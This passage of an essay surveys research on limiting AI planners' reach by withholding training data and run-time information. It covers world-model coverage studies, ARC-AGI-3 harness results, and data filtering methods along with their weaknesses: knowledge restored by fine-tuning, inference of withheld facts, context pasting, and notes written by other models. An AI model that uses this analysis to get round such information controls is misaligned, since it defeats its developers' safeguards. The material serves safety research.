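### Fifty recordings of an unfamiliar task

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) changed the data, whereas *AnyGoal* kept the data and changed the goals. Hansen and Wang assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects, mazes and arcade games, with every action recorded. The behaviour ranged from expert control to random movement. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

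Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for a predicted future that looks plausible but is wrong. A model shown an unfamiliar maze might redraw it with the walls of a maze from its training data. In Pong, it might put the ball back in play just after a point. A model might also ignore the action, which is the problem of habits described earlier. Hansen and Wang attribute all of these failures to gaps in the training data's coverage. On maps of four tasks, errors were largest where recordings were sparse, especially around the edges of the region they covered.

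They also developed warning signals that don't require knowing the true outcome. One measures how much the model's predictions vary when it starts from different random noise. In 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the actual error. This shows that failures are predictable, but not that poor coverage causes them.

Hansen and Wang also tested how well various measures could identify tasks on which the model did no better than repeating the last frame. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect identification, their signals scored between 0.92 and 0.94. Distance to the nearest neighbours, a more direct measure of coverage, scored 0.73, while the amount of movement in the scene scored 0.93 by itself. So fast-changing scenes may be hard to predict however well the data cover them. The number of frames per task scored 0.53, hardly better than guessing,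 which suggests that the amount of data on a task is a poor measure of its coverage.

The interventions are better evidence about causes. Tasks with long episodes dominated the original training, and the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of all frames while the 20 smallest supplied 0.7%. Further training on the same recordings, with each task sampled equally often, made predictions on held-out recordings slightly more accurate and more responsive to actions.

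Hansen and Wang collected 50 recordings of each of the ten held-back tasks from each of several sources and trained the model further on them, along with the same number of recordings from ten familiar tasks. The next table shows the results on the held-back tasks. Prediction quality is measured in decibels relative to a forecast that just repeats the last frame, so a negative number means the model did worse than that forecast. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions without a planner scored 0.118.

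| Source of the new recordings | Prediction quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Experts | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources together | +4.0 | 0.390 |

"Curiosity" here means that the system chose and carried out actions whose results it expected to predict badly. With no expert to imitate, it came within about 10% of the score reached using expert recordings. A system that can choose its own experiences may therefore need few of them to extend its reach, but it still has to gather them in the environment that someone wanted to keep from it.

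The result has several limits. All ten tasks came from families of tasks in the original training, although Hansen and Wang describe the environments as entirely unseen. They tested only one amount of data, so we don't know whether fewer than 50 recordings would be enough. They report no model trained from scratch on the same 50, so we can't calculate how much the earlier training helped. Each planning score is based on three attempts per task, which makes small differences unreliable. On the ten familiar tasks, the model trained on all sources scored 0.308, below the 0.384 for the model trained on human play alone.

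The planner didn't stay entirely fixed either, because its search starts from the suggestions of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. This may explain the result in the table's first row, where a model with useless predictions still planned more than twice as well as chance. It may also explain why recordings of doing nothing improved the predictions but lowered the planning score. If the policy learned to do nothing, the search would have started from worse suggestions.

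Prediction quality improved so much mainly because the model learned to encode the new images. When Hansen and Wang used the random recordings to retrain only the part that predicts the effects of actions, quality stayed at −11.3. It rose to +2.7 when they also retrained the part that encodes images. Image encoders trained by others on much larger collections handled the unfamiliar tasks about as well as the familiar ones, without any retraining. Data from elsewhere may therefore already provide part of what a planner lacks in a new domain, though Hansen and Wang didn't test those encoders in planning.

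### Varied behaviour or expert behaviour

Recordings of experts show the actions that matter for a task, while varied recordings show what happens after other actions. A planner has to compare good actions with bad ones, so it might seem to need varied recordings more.

In Hansen and Wang's experiment, the model trained on human play predicted better on a mixed test than the model trained on expert recordings, but their planning scores were the same. The model trained on human play had clearly higher prediction quality on recordings of human play (+5.6 against +3.0) and slightly lower quality on expert recordings (+2.2 against +2.6). Random behaviour is also varied, but it rarely reaches the situations that a task requires, such as having a ball in the cup.

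This suggests that whether the training data cover enough depends on which plans the search will consider. Expert data may be enough for a planner that stays close to expert behaviour, as they were on the original *AnyGoal* tasks. A planner that has a new goal, or that searches widely for unusual plans, needs data on actions that no expert would take.

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained several methods on the same expert recordings of Push-T. LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time and DINO-WM 92%, while TD-MPC2, a planning method that normally gathers its own data, succeeded only 12% of the time. A method that copied the experts' actions without planning succeeded 75% of the time. Maes and colleagues conjecture that TD-MPC2 chose actions outside the expert data and that its model made misleading predictions for them.

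### Small changes in appearance

Maes and colleagues also ran the same trained models with the same planner on versions of Push-T in which they had changed the colour, size or shape of the objects, or the colour of the background. Without changes, LeWorldModel succeeded 50.8% of the time in this test, well below its 94% in their standard test, so the drops are best judged against 50.8%. Its success rate fell to 6% with a different background colour, and to 12% with either a differently coloured agent or a differently shaped block. The method that Sobal and colleagues used fell to 6% with a different background colour but stayed at 52% with a differently shaped agent.

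Background colour does not affect how a block slides, so a system that had learned the mechanics and could still perceive the scene would have performed well. These systems were apparently misled by an irrelevant feature that had been constant in training. A safety engineer could not rely on such a limit, because nobody chose it and a developer could probably remove much of it by training with varied colours.

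In a separate test, Maes and colleagues planned from 256 recorded starting points at each of four levels of unfamiliarity, ranging from the training recordings to random behaviour with every visual feature changed. Prediction errors grew with unfamiliarity. But at each level, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a run's error was a poor predictor of whether its plan would work. This is consistent with the simulation lemma, which doesn't rule out good plans from poor models.

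### Which claim about data these results support

These experiments repeatedly contradict the claim that any learner gets the same reach from a dataset. Sensorimotor World Model and LeWorldModel got very different results on Avoid-T after learning from the same task, and so did the models with true states. On Maes and colleagues' recordings, one method scored 12% and another 94%. Inductive bias is therefore a large part of what determines reach in working systems.

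The more modest claim, that data determine the reach of a given learner, fits the evidence well. When Hansen and Wang gave the same architecture recordings of new tasks, its predictions went from useless to fairly good. When Nam and colleagues moved the same models to new kinds of contact, success nearly always fell, but seldom to zero. Unlike the courier's search, which stops where its table ends, these planners become less reliable as they move away from their data. For someone trying to prevent a planner from extracting pegs, a success rate of one in five is still too high, especially if the planner can try again.

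The results provide less evidence on whether data are necessary, if "data" means information from any source, because no experiment removed all information about a domain. The new goals used familiar objects, the new tasks came from familiar families, and some image encoders had already learned from other collections.

The experiments also don't refute the view that search is a general skill, because Nam and colleagues gave every model a search that programmers had written and that could not improve with practice. The search succeeded on free movement when it used true states, which shows that one search can work for new goals when the model is good enough. Both sides already accept this.

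### From small models to large ones

Hansen and Wang's model and LeWorldModel are both small compared with large language models, and both work in simulations. Hansen and Wang say they don't know whether their findings hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots.

Some of the results should hold for models of any size. A large model can also fit expert recordings perfectly while ignoring actions, and a larger network doesn't supply facts that its data leave undetermined. The success rates and the figure of 50 recordings are much less likely to carry over to larger models. Large models usually train on broader data, so a combination missing from one task's recordings may occur elsewhere in that data. They may also learn mechanisms that apply across many tasks, and so need fewer new recordings. But size doesn't guarantee this, and DINO-WM still fell from 74% to 11% on Avoid-T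 even though its encoder had already been trained extensively on pictures.

None of these studies varied model size while holding the data and the planner fixed, so they can't show how quickly the gaps would close as models grow. Until someone runs that experiment, a small model's failure outside its data is weak evidence that a larger one would fail too. It is even weaker evidence about language models, because their training text describes many situations and actions that no robot recorded, and they have no separate search to hold fixed.

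## Learning new domains after training has ended

In most of the experiments on learned world models, learning stopped before planning began. But many AI systems in everyday use read documents, run tools and see the results of their actions, and they can plan with what they learn. This is a serious objection to the claim that training data determine a planner's reach. If the general part of a system is its learning procedure, and some form of that procedure still runs in use, the system can build a model of a domain its training data never covered.

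In the earlier notation, training turns a dataset into a model, M = L(D). For a system that learns in use, training produces a network N that is itself a learning procedure. Let C stand for everything the system has received since training, including instructions, documents, observations and its own notes. The world model that it plans with is then

M = N(C), where N = L(D)

If a planner keeps learning after training, its reach depends on its later experience (C) as well as its training data (D). AIXI is the extreme case, because it has no training data and learns everything from C.

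### Three routes to new knowledge

Suppose an operator sends the courier robot, trained only on rooms 1 to 8, to room 10.

The robot might learn a building's layout from a floor plan in its instructions. Language models learn in a similar way from their *context window*, the text and images they can consider at once. A model can learn facts, a notation, or the rules of a game this way. The network's weights stay the same, so whatever the model learns disappears when the text leaves the window, unless it is saved elsewhere. The model can use only what somebody has already written down and what fits in the window, and it may misread a long or unfamiliar document.

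If there is no floor plan, the robot can try the door at the east end of room 8. It finds room 9 and comes back, which adds two moves to its table and raises its reach from 56 orders to 72. By acting, a system can learn things that nobody has recorded and test the exact actions its plan depends on. The observations usually go into the same temporary memory as other context, so they last no longer than the rest of it. The main limits are that trying things uses resources and can be dangerous. If the door opens onto a stairwell, for example, the robot may fall and be unable to try again.

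The operator could also retrain the network every night on that day's observations. Changes to the weights last until someone replaces them, and weights can hold far more than a context window. But updating them requires access to the weights, computing power and some way to tell which answers were right, and it can damage older skills. The world model that adapted to new tasks from 50 recordings learned by updating its weights.

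*Test-time training* is a short-lived version of this kind of learning, in which a system trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before it answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the technique reached 53.5% in a 2024 competition on ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet proposed in 2019. A year later, the winning team used it on a harder set and scored 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters that had also trained on synthetic data. If the system discards the new weights after each puzzle, the learning lasts no longer than learning in context.

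### How a network can learn to learn

A network can still learn after its weights are fixed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) gave a clear early demonstration with DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA. AdA acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many tasks have rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and other objects appear. Some or all of these rules can be hidden from the agent, so it has to experiment.

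Each attempt at a task, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. During training, an episode consisted of up to six trials at the same task. The world reset after each trial, but the agent's memory reset only at the end of the episode. Training therefore favoured networks that used early trials to do better in later ones.

Suppose a task requires bringing together the right pair of objects out of ten possible pairs, and each trial leaves time to test two. An agent that forgets everything between trials succeeds 20% of the time, or an average of 1.2 times in six trials. An agent that remembers which pairs failed will find the right one by the fifth trial at the latest, and can repeat it from then on. It succeeds an average of 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 = 4 times. Since training strengthens whatever earns more reward, it pushes the agent's network toward remembering and testing. When the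 training tasks vary widely, no fixed answer works for all of them, and the network ends up with a general method for finding answers.

AdA adapted to tasks it had never seen within minutes, about as fast as trained human players, without any change to its weights. Its memory mattered a great deal, since networks that could look back over stored experience adapted in this world while a plain recurrent network couldn't. The choice of training tasks also mattered, and the team kept selecting ones at the edge of what the agent could do.

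AdA's training data did not contain the hidden rules of the test tasks, but AdA learned from the data what such rules are like. This is an inductive bias acquired from experience, much like a robot's expectation of a ninth room after forty corridors. *Human-Timescale Adaptation* gives no reason to think AdA could have learned chess. AdA also doesn't search through possible futures while it plays, because its network picks actions directly.

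Today's leading run-time learners are language models, which acquired the ability differently, from large amounts of text and then from practice at reasoning. Much of their memory can be ordinary writing. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that revises its own notes as it plays unfamiliar games, both on a schedule and whenever it loses or completes a level. Each note has a rating from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule that play has repeatedly confirmed. The underlying language model doesn't change. Anyone can read what this agent has learned, whereas AdA held what it learned within an episode only as activity inside a network.

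### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests run-time learning more directly than most benchmarks. It is a collection of small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing on the screen explains what the keys do or how to win. In the official test, the Foundation gives language models no tools and only a short prompt saying that they are playing a game and that the goal is to win.

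A player therefore has to work out what each action does, what rules govern the objects and what ends a level, and then plan with that knowledge. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers excluded letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid similarities with existing games. They assumed only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The private games are harder, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public ones.

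The score measures how much experience a player needs. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions that the AI system took and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15. A system that matched the baseline on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

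The Foundation's claim that humans can solve every game applies to people as a group. Ten people tried each game, and the game qualified if at least two of them completed every level.

### The rise in scores during 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on July 24. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All four are official scores on private games, from a setup that ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness.

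A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines how much of the earlier play the model still has at each turn. In the Standard harness, the model chooses notes to carry forward, and its hidden reasoning is lost between turns. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the hidden reasoning and compresses long histories instead of cutting them off. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

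| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted 99.9% is the best result in the right-hand column. Both columns describe the same model, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% doesn't mean that the model improved. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also warns against comparing 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

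For the question of reach, the comparison between the columns is more useful than the record. The weights and the games stayed the same, and at maximum effort the score rose by 36 points when the system could keep more of its own experience. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other. (ARC Prize doesn't explain why Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it wrote more of its thinking into the notes.)

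GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning and compressed histories. That score and the 7.8% figure may come from different sets of games, since 38.3 is almost five times 7.8 but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain.

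People can also put knowledge of the games into a harness. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few public games. In another game, it scored 0% with and without that harness. Retained memory differs because it contains only what the model has seen and worked out for itself.

### World models that Astra wrote during play

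Astra recorded what it learned in notes, using a compact notation it invented for each game. The notes covered where objects were, what each control did and which actions to take in which order. In a separate setup called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and for the guards' movements, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. In this setup, the language model worked as a learning procedure that turned observations into an explicit world model with a planner to search it.

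Astra didn't need much experience to do this. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. This suggests that developers may not be able to keep a system out of a domain by allowing it only a little experience there.

However, the games are much easier to learn than most real-world domains. ARC Prize points out that their rules are deterministic and their goals fixed. Actions are quick, and many mistakes are reversible. In chemistry, one observation may take a day in a laboratory, and a bad experiment can destroy the equipment. Astra's results show that a system can learn a small, well-behaved domain from its own observations, which refutes the claim that reach is fixed when training ends. They provide much less evidence about how fast it could learn a large domain.

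### A reply on behalf of training data

Defenders of the data view can answer that the ability to learn quickly also came from training. AdA had practised on a vast number of tasks with hidden rules, and language models may have had similar practice. Before the scores rose, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued that reasoning models work well only in domains that their training covers and where a program can check the answers.

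The games may also be less new to the models than to people. Developers can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The format of ARC-AGI-3 was also public by the time developers finished Opus 5 and Astra. If they trained these models on many similar games, it is less surprising that Astra needed fewer actions than people, who were playing for the first time.

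Earlier failures also suggest that models interpret new games in terms of games they already know. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a game about mirror images, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect but kept returning to ideas from Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

The most direct evidence for this reply comes from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same kind, though his test can't show what Anthropic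 trained it on.

Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, objected that one bad result may be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while scoring far lower overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 improved more broadly on Witness, but by much less. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* adds a little evidence from a different format. James reports that Opus 5 was the first model to finish his text adventure with his harness. It guessed that a crank turned one of the rooms, walked east to check, found nothing changed and tried another explanation. But James had adjusted the harness the night before, and text adventures have been around for decades, so the training text probably includes many.

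The rise probably comes partly from practice on similar games and partly from a broader improvement. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributes.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A developer could test this by further training two copies of the same model, one on interactive puzzle games and the other, for the same amount, on unrelated tasks such as programming and mathematics. Both copies would then try to learn a range of new domains, from games like those in ARC-AGI-3 to a text world or a simulated laboratory with invented chemistry. First-time human players would provide a baseline for each domain, so that a hard domain isn't mistaken for an unfamiliar one. Each domain would need many separate tasks, which would answer Kamradt's objection about isolated results.

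If the copy that practised on puzzles needed fewer actions only in puzzle games, the practice taught it about that kind of game. If it needed fewer actions everywhere, the practice improved its ability to learn. If the two copies did equally well even on puzzle games, the resemblance between the games and the training material would matter little. This test resembles the one for transfer of planning skill, but it counts actions in a new domain instead of training data. Outsiders can approximate it with unpublished games, but they can't remove the puzzle practice from a finished model.

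The claim that training data alone set a planner's reach is wrong whatever this test shows. Even if training taught Astra only how to learn puzzle games, Astra still learned the rules of each new game after training. Its training data limited what it could learn easily, but that range is wider than what it already knew.

### What a bound on inputs must cover

Anyone who wants to limit a system's reach by limiting its information therefore has to control C as well as D. Drexler's condition already implies this, because it requires the information to be absent in both training and use. Run-time learning shows how much it takes to keep information absent in use.

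Training data still matter, both because they describe particular domains and because they give a planner practice at learning. But choosing the data carefully does little to limit the planner's reach if a user can paste a textbook into its context. This problem arises with language models trained on filtered data when people give them the missing information. Tools extend a model's reach further. A search engine gives it access to much of what its developers left out. A code interpreter adds no facts about a domain, but it lets the model store its guesses as programs and test them.

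Observations are harder to control because a system needs them to do its job. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets all its information about a particular game from its own observations, and it decides which ones to collect. An engineer can't withhold them without stopping the game, but can practically control which environments the system may act in.

Memory determines how much of this learning accumulates. Drexler's checkpoint/restart would stop slow accumulation from task to task, but it wouldn't have stopped Astra from learning a game within a single session. The memory that works best is also difficult to inspect, because the Provider Adapter harness retains reasoning that even ARC Prize can't see. The Standard harness keeps notes that people can read.

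A model can also use notes written by another model. Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, reports that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 games by itself and 96.42 with notes written by GPT-5.6. These are the company's own figures, and the notes may have contained solutions to the same games. Even so, a developer who filters one model's training data, documents and tools must also check what other models write for it.

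## Withholding subjects from the training data of language models

Developers can try to keep a language model from learning about a subject by removing that subject from its training data, which researchers call *data filtering*. In the earlier notation, the developers replace the dataset D with a smaller one, D′, and train the same kind of network on it. The new model, L(D′), may still have learned something about the subject, either because the filter missed some of the text or because the model inferred the missing facts from the text that remained.

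The courier robot's logs of rooms 9 to 12 are easy to keep out of its training data because each log includes the room number. Text is harder to sort by subject because an article about a footballer may describe a knee operation, and a novel may contain a page of accurate information about nursing.

### Removing whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter that works on whole documents. They wanted models that lacked a body of specialist biology that people could misuse, and they measured it with published questions that are fairly harmless in themselves. Their filter works in steps:

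1. A language model reads a collection of documents on the subject and lists their characteristic terms.
2. A program searches every training document for those terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to concern the withheld subject.
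4. The program deletes the documents that score above a threshold and puts the others back.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, because the word search uses very little computing and the classifier runs only on the documents that the search has flagged.

Filtering out a subject also removes some knowledge of neighbouring subjects, because harmless documents share the subject's vocabulary. In the data for the last stage of training, the word list flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier cleared almost half of those. Using the classifier saves a lot of ordinary science, but it may let through some documents on the subject that the word list would have caught. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with two filters, one that used the word list alone throughout and one that added the classifier for the last stage.

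### What the filtered models lacked

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For comparison, they trained a model of the same design on the same number of tokens of unfiltered data.

A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On the standard test for this subject, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing among the four options scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models whose knowledge O'Brien and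 colleagues had suppressed after training. The researchers saw no loss of the filtered models' ability on unrelated subjects, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

Suppression and filtering differed more when the models received further training. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on text about the withheld subject. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either. We'd expect this if suppression hides knowledge that is still in the network, while filtering stops the network from acquiring it.

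O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is a small amount. It is less than a thousandth of what the models originally trained on, and somebody who can run a hundred steps can usually run many more. They think good text on the subject may be harder to obtain than the computing power, but they did not test this.

The filtered models still answered questions about the subject well when given a passage that contained the answer. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and apply them, so it does not prevent the run-time learning described earlier.

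### Removing single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents cannot remove an unwanted passage without also removing the harmless text around it. If a 1,000-word article about a footballer includes 40 words on his knee operation, the filter can either delete the article and lose 960 harmless words, or keep it and let through 40 words of medicine. Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from English documents that sometimes quoted a little French.

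Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the 40 words. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the subject closest to medicine.

Rathi and Radford began by labelling tokens as medical or not. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which respond to a recognisable topic. About 600 features responded to medicine, and a token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. Running the autoencoder on the entire dataset would have taken too much computation, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of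 each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program.

A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it and adjusting its parameters after each error. Rathi and Radford changed this process in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't adjust its parameters for errors in predicting them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads the original. Masking keeps sentences intact, which helps the model learn from the harmless words around a medical phrase. But it may also let the model learn something about medical words by seeing them in context.

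Rathi and Radford compared the side effects of filtering tokens and filtering documents by training models with 521 million parameters, with filters set to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced performance in medicine by the same amount, filtering tokens reduced performance in biology less. In their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to around chance. Scores in biology fell slightly, and those in other sciences and the humanities did not fall noticeably.

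The models' written answers to health questions were also poor. One began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Rathi and Radford report a tenfold drop in correctness in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. Yet the models could still recognise medical questions, and those trained with removal learned to refuse them more reliably than the unfiltered model.

Filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford randomly flipped a small share of the labels. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting anything that looks even slightly medical, but then the model loses more of what it would have learned about other subjects.

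### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared them by *compute slowdown*, which measures how much less computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match their largest filtered model, an unfiltered model needed less than 1/7,000 of the computing when the filter removed tokens, and about 1/30 when it removed whole documents.

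The slowdown grew with model size. To see why it can grow, suppose that training with an amount of computing C gives an unfiltered model a prediction error on medical text of A·C^(−a), and gives a filtered model an error of B·C^(−b). An unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount c matches the filtered one when

A·c^(−a) = B·C^(−b)

and solving for the ratio gives

slowdown = C/c = (B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

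Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improve more slowly at medicine, so b is smaller than a and the slowdown grows with model size. If a and b were equal, the slowdown would be the same at every size. If b were half of a, 100 times as much computing would make the slowdown 10 times as large. A likely reason is that larger models also train on more text, which gives an unfiltered model much more medicine but a filtered model only the little that slips through the filter.

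The slowdown compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one, so it can grow even while the filtered model gets better at medicine. In the formula, the filtered model's error keeps falling as long as b is above zero. A growing slowdown therefore doesn't guarantee that the filtered model will stay below a fixed level of skill, which a developer may need.

The figure of 7,000 also doesn't apply to teaching the model medicine afterwards, which takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. Larger models needed less further training, as a share of their original training, to catch up with an unfiltered model. Still, teaching a model medicine took about 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after a leading method of suppressing knowledge in a trained model.

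Rathi and Radford's largest model is small by current standards. They say the trend could reverse at some point, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. It might also infer the subject from everything else, without those passages.

### Inferring a missing fact

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can piece together a fact that no training document states. They gave five real cities made-up names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then trained GPT-3.5 further on statements of the distance or direction between each renamed city and places covered in its earlier training, all at least 2,000 kilometres from that city. One statement puts City 50337 about 16,900 kilometres from Sydney.

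That distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from another known place gives another circle, and the two usually cross at two points. A third distance usually settles which point is right. Each made-up city had about 5,000 slightly inaccurate measurements, so together they almost fully determined its location, although no single measurement did.

After this training, Treutlein and colleagues asked the models what City 50337 was. The models gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten trained models and all five cities. They could also answer questions about the country and its food. They did this without writing out any reasoning, and their training had included no such questions.

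The model inferred the location of City 50337 from the measurements, and it had learned in earlier training that the city at that location is called Paris. If developers had removed every mention of Paris from the earlier training data, the model might have placed City 50337 in northern France, but it could not have named the city.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them, so the ability may grow with scale. But they also found it unreliable, and thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could infer anything dangerous this way. They trained the models on thousands of statements about one narrow question, whereas hints about a withheld subject would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. The experiment therefore shows that such inference is possible, but not how much today's models can infer. Those models are much stronger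 and can reason at length before they answer, which Treutlein and colleagues did not allow.

A later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), reports that language models can use facts from earlier training data to make inferences about examples of behaviour they are given later. It suggests that this ability could explain an earlier finding that models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable. If so, developers can't judge each dataset separately, because a harmless set of facts and a harmless set of examples might together reveal something that neither contains.

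The filtering experiments are indirect evidence on the same point. Rathi and Radford left nearly all of biology in the training data, and their largest filtered models still scored around chance on the medical exams, so models of that size evidently don't work out much medicine from biology.

### What can be inferred in principle

Reasoning can't supply a contingent fact (one that could easily have been otherwise), such as a password or the name of a drug, just as it can't supply the unknown language in Drexler's example. A model that guesses ten independent facts, each with two equally likely possibilities, gets them all right on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. If a plan works only when all ten are right, it will nearly always fail unless the planner can check its guesses along the way.

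Other facts follow from what a model has learned from the rest of its training data. Deleting every copy of a mathematical proof, for example, only makes the result harder to find, and the difficulty falls as models get better at reasoning.

Most practical knowledge is neither arbitrary, like a password, nor fully deducible, like a mathematical proof. The right dose of a medicine depends on chemistry and physiology, but nobody can calculate it reliably from general principles, and doctors learned it from trials. A model without the results of those trials might still narrow the dose to a range. It is hard to predict how much narrower that range will get as models improve, as Drexler acknowledged when he discussed what a distilled learner could infer.

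### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Training a model only on old text withholds both later events, such as elections and wars, and later scientific ideas. The model should know nothing about the events, but it might work out one of the ideas. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

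They tested what it expected of the future with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. For each description, they calculated

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / (length in bytes)

A byte is roughly one letter. At a surprise of 1.0, the model gives a 100-letter description a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. At 1.2, the probability is 2⁻¹²⁰, about a million times smaller. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

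Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise with their own model, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and several other historical models on 2,344 events. A modern model showed no comparable rise, so the later events aren't simply harder to predict for all models. But part of the increase may come from new words and names rather than ignorance of what happened. A model trained only on text up to 1913 would give "television" a low probability in any sentence.

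Talkie's description of the present seems to reflect ignorance of contingent facts. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

Levine and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove documents with signs of a later date, but some later knowledge still got in. An earlier version of talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933 and could name laws he signed. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. So, depending on the question, the same model can treat a war as unlikely in one answer and give facts about it in another. Testing whether a filtered model lacks knowledge of a subject therefore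 requires asking about it in several ways.

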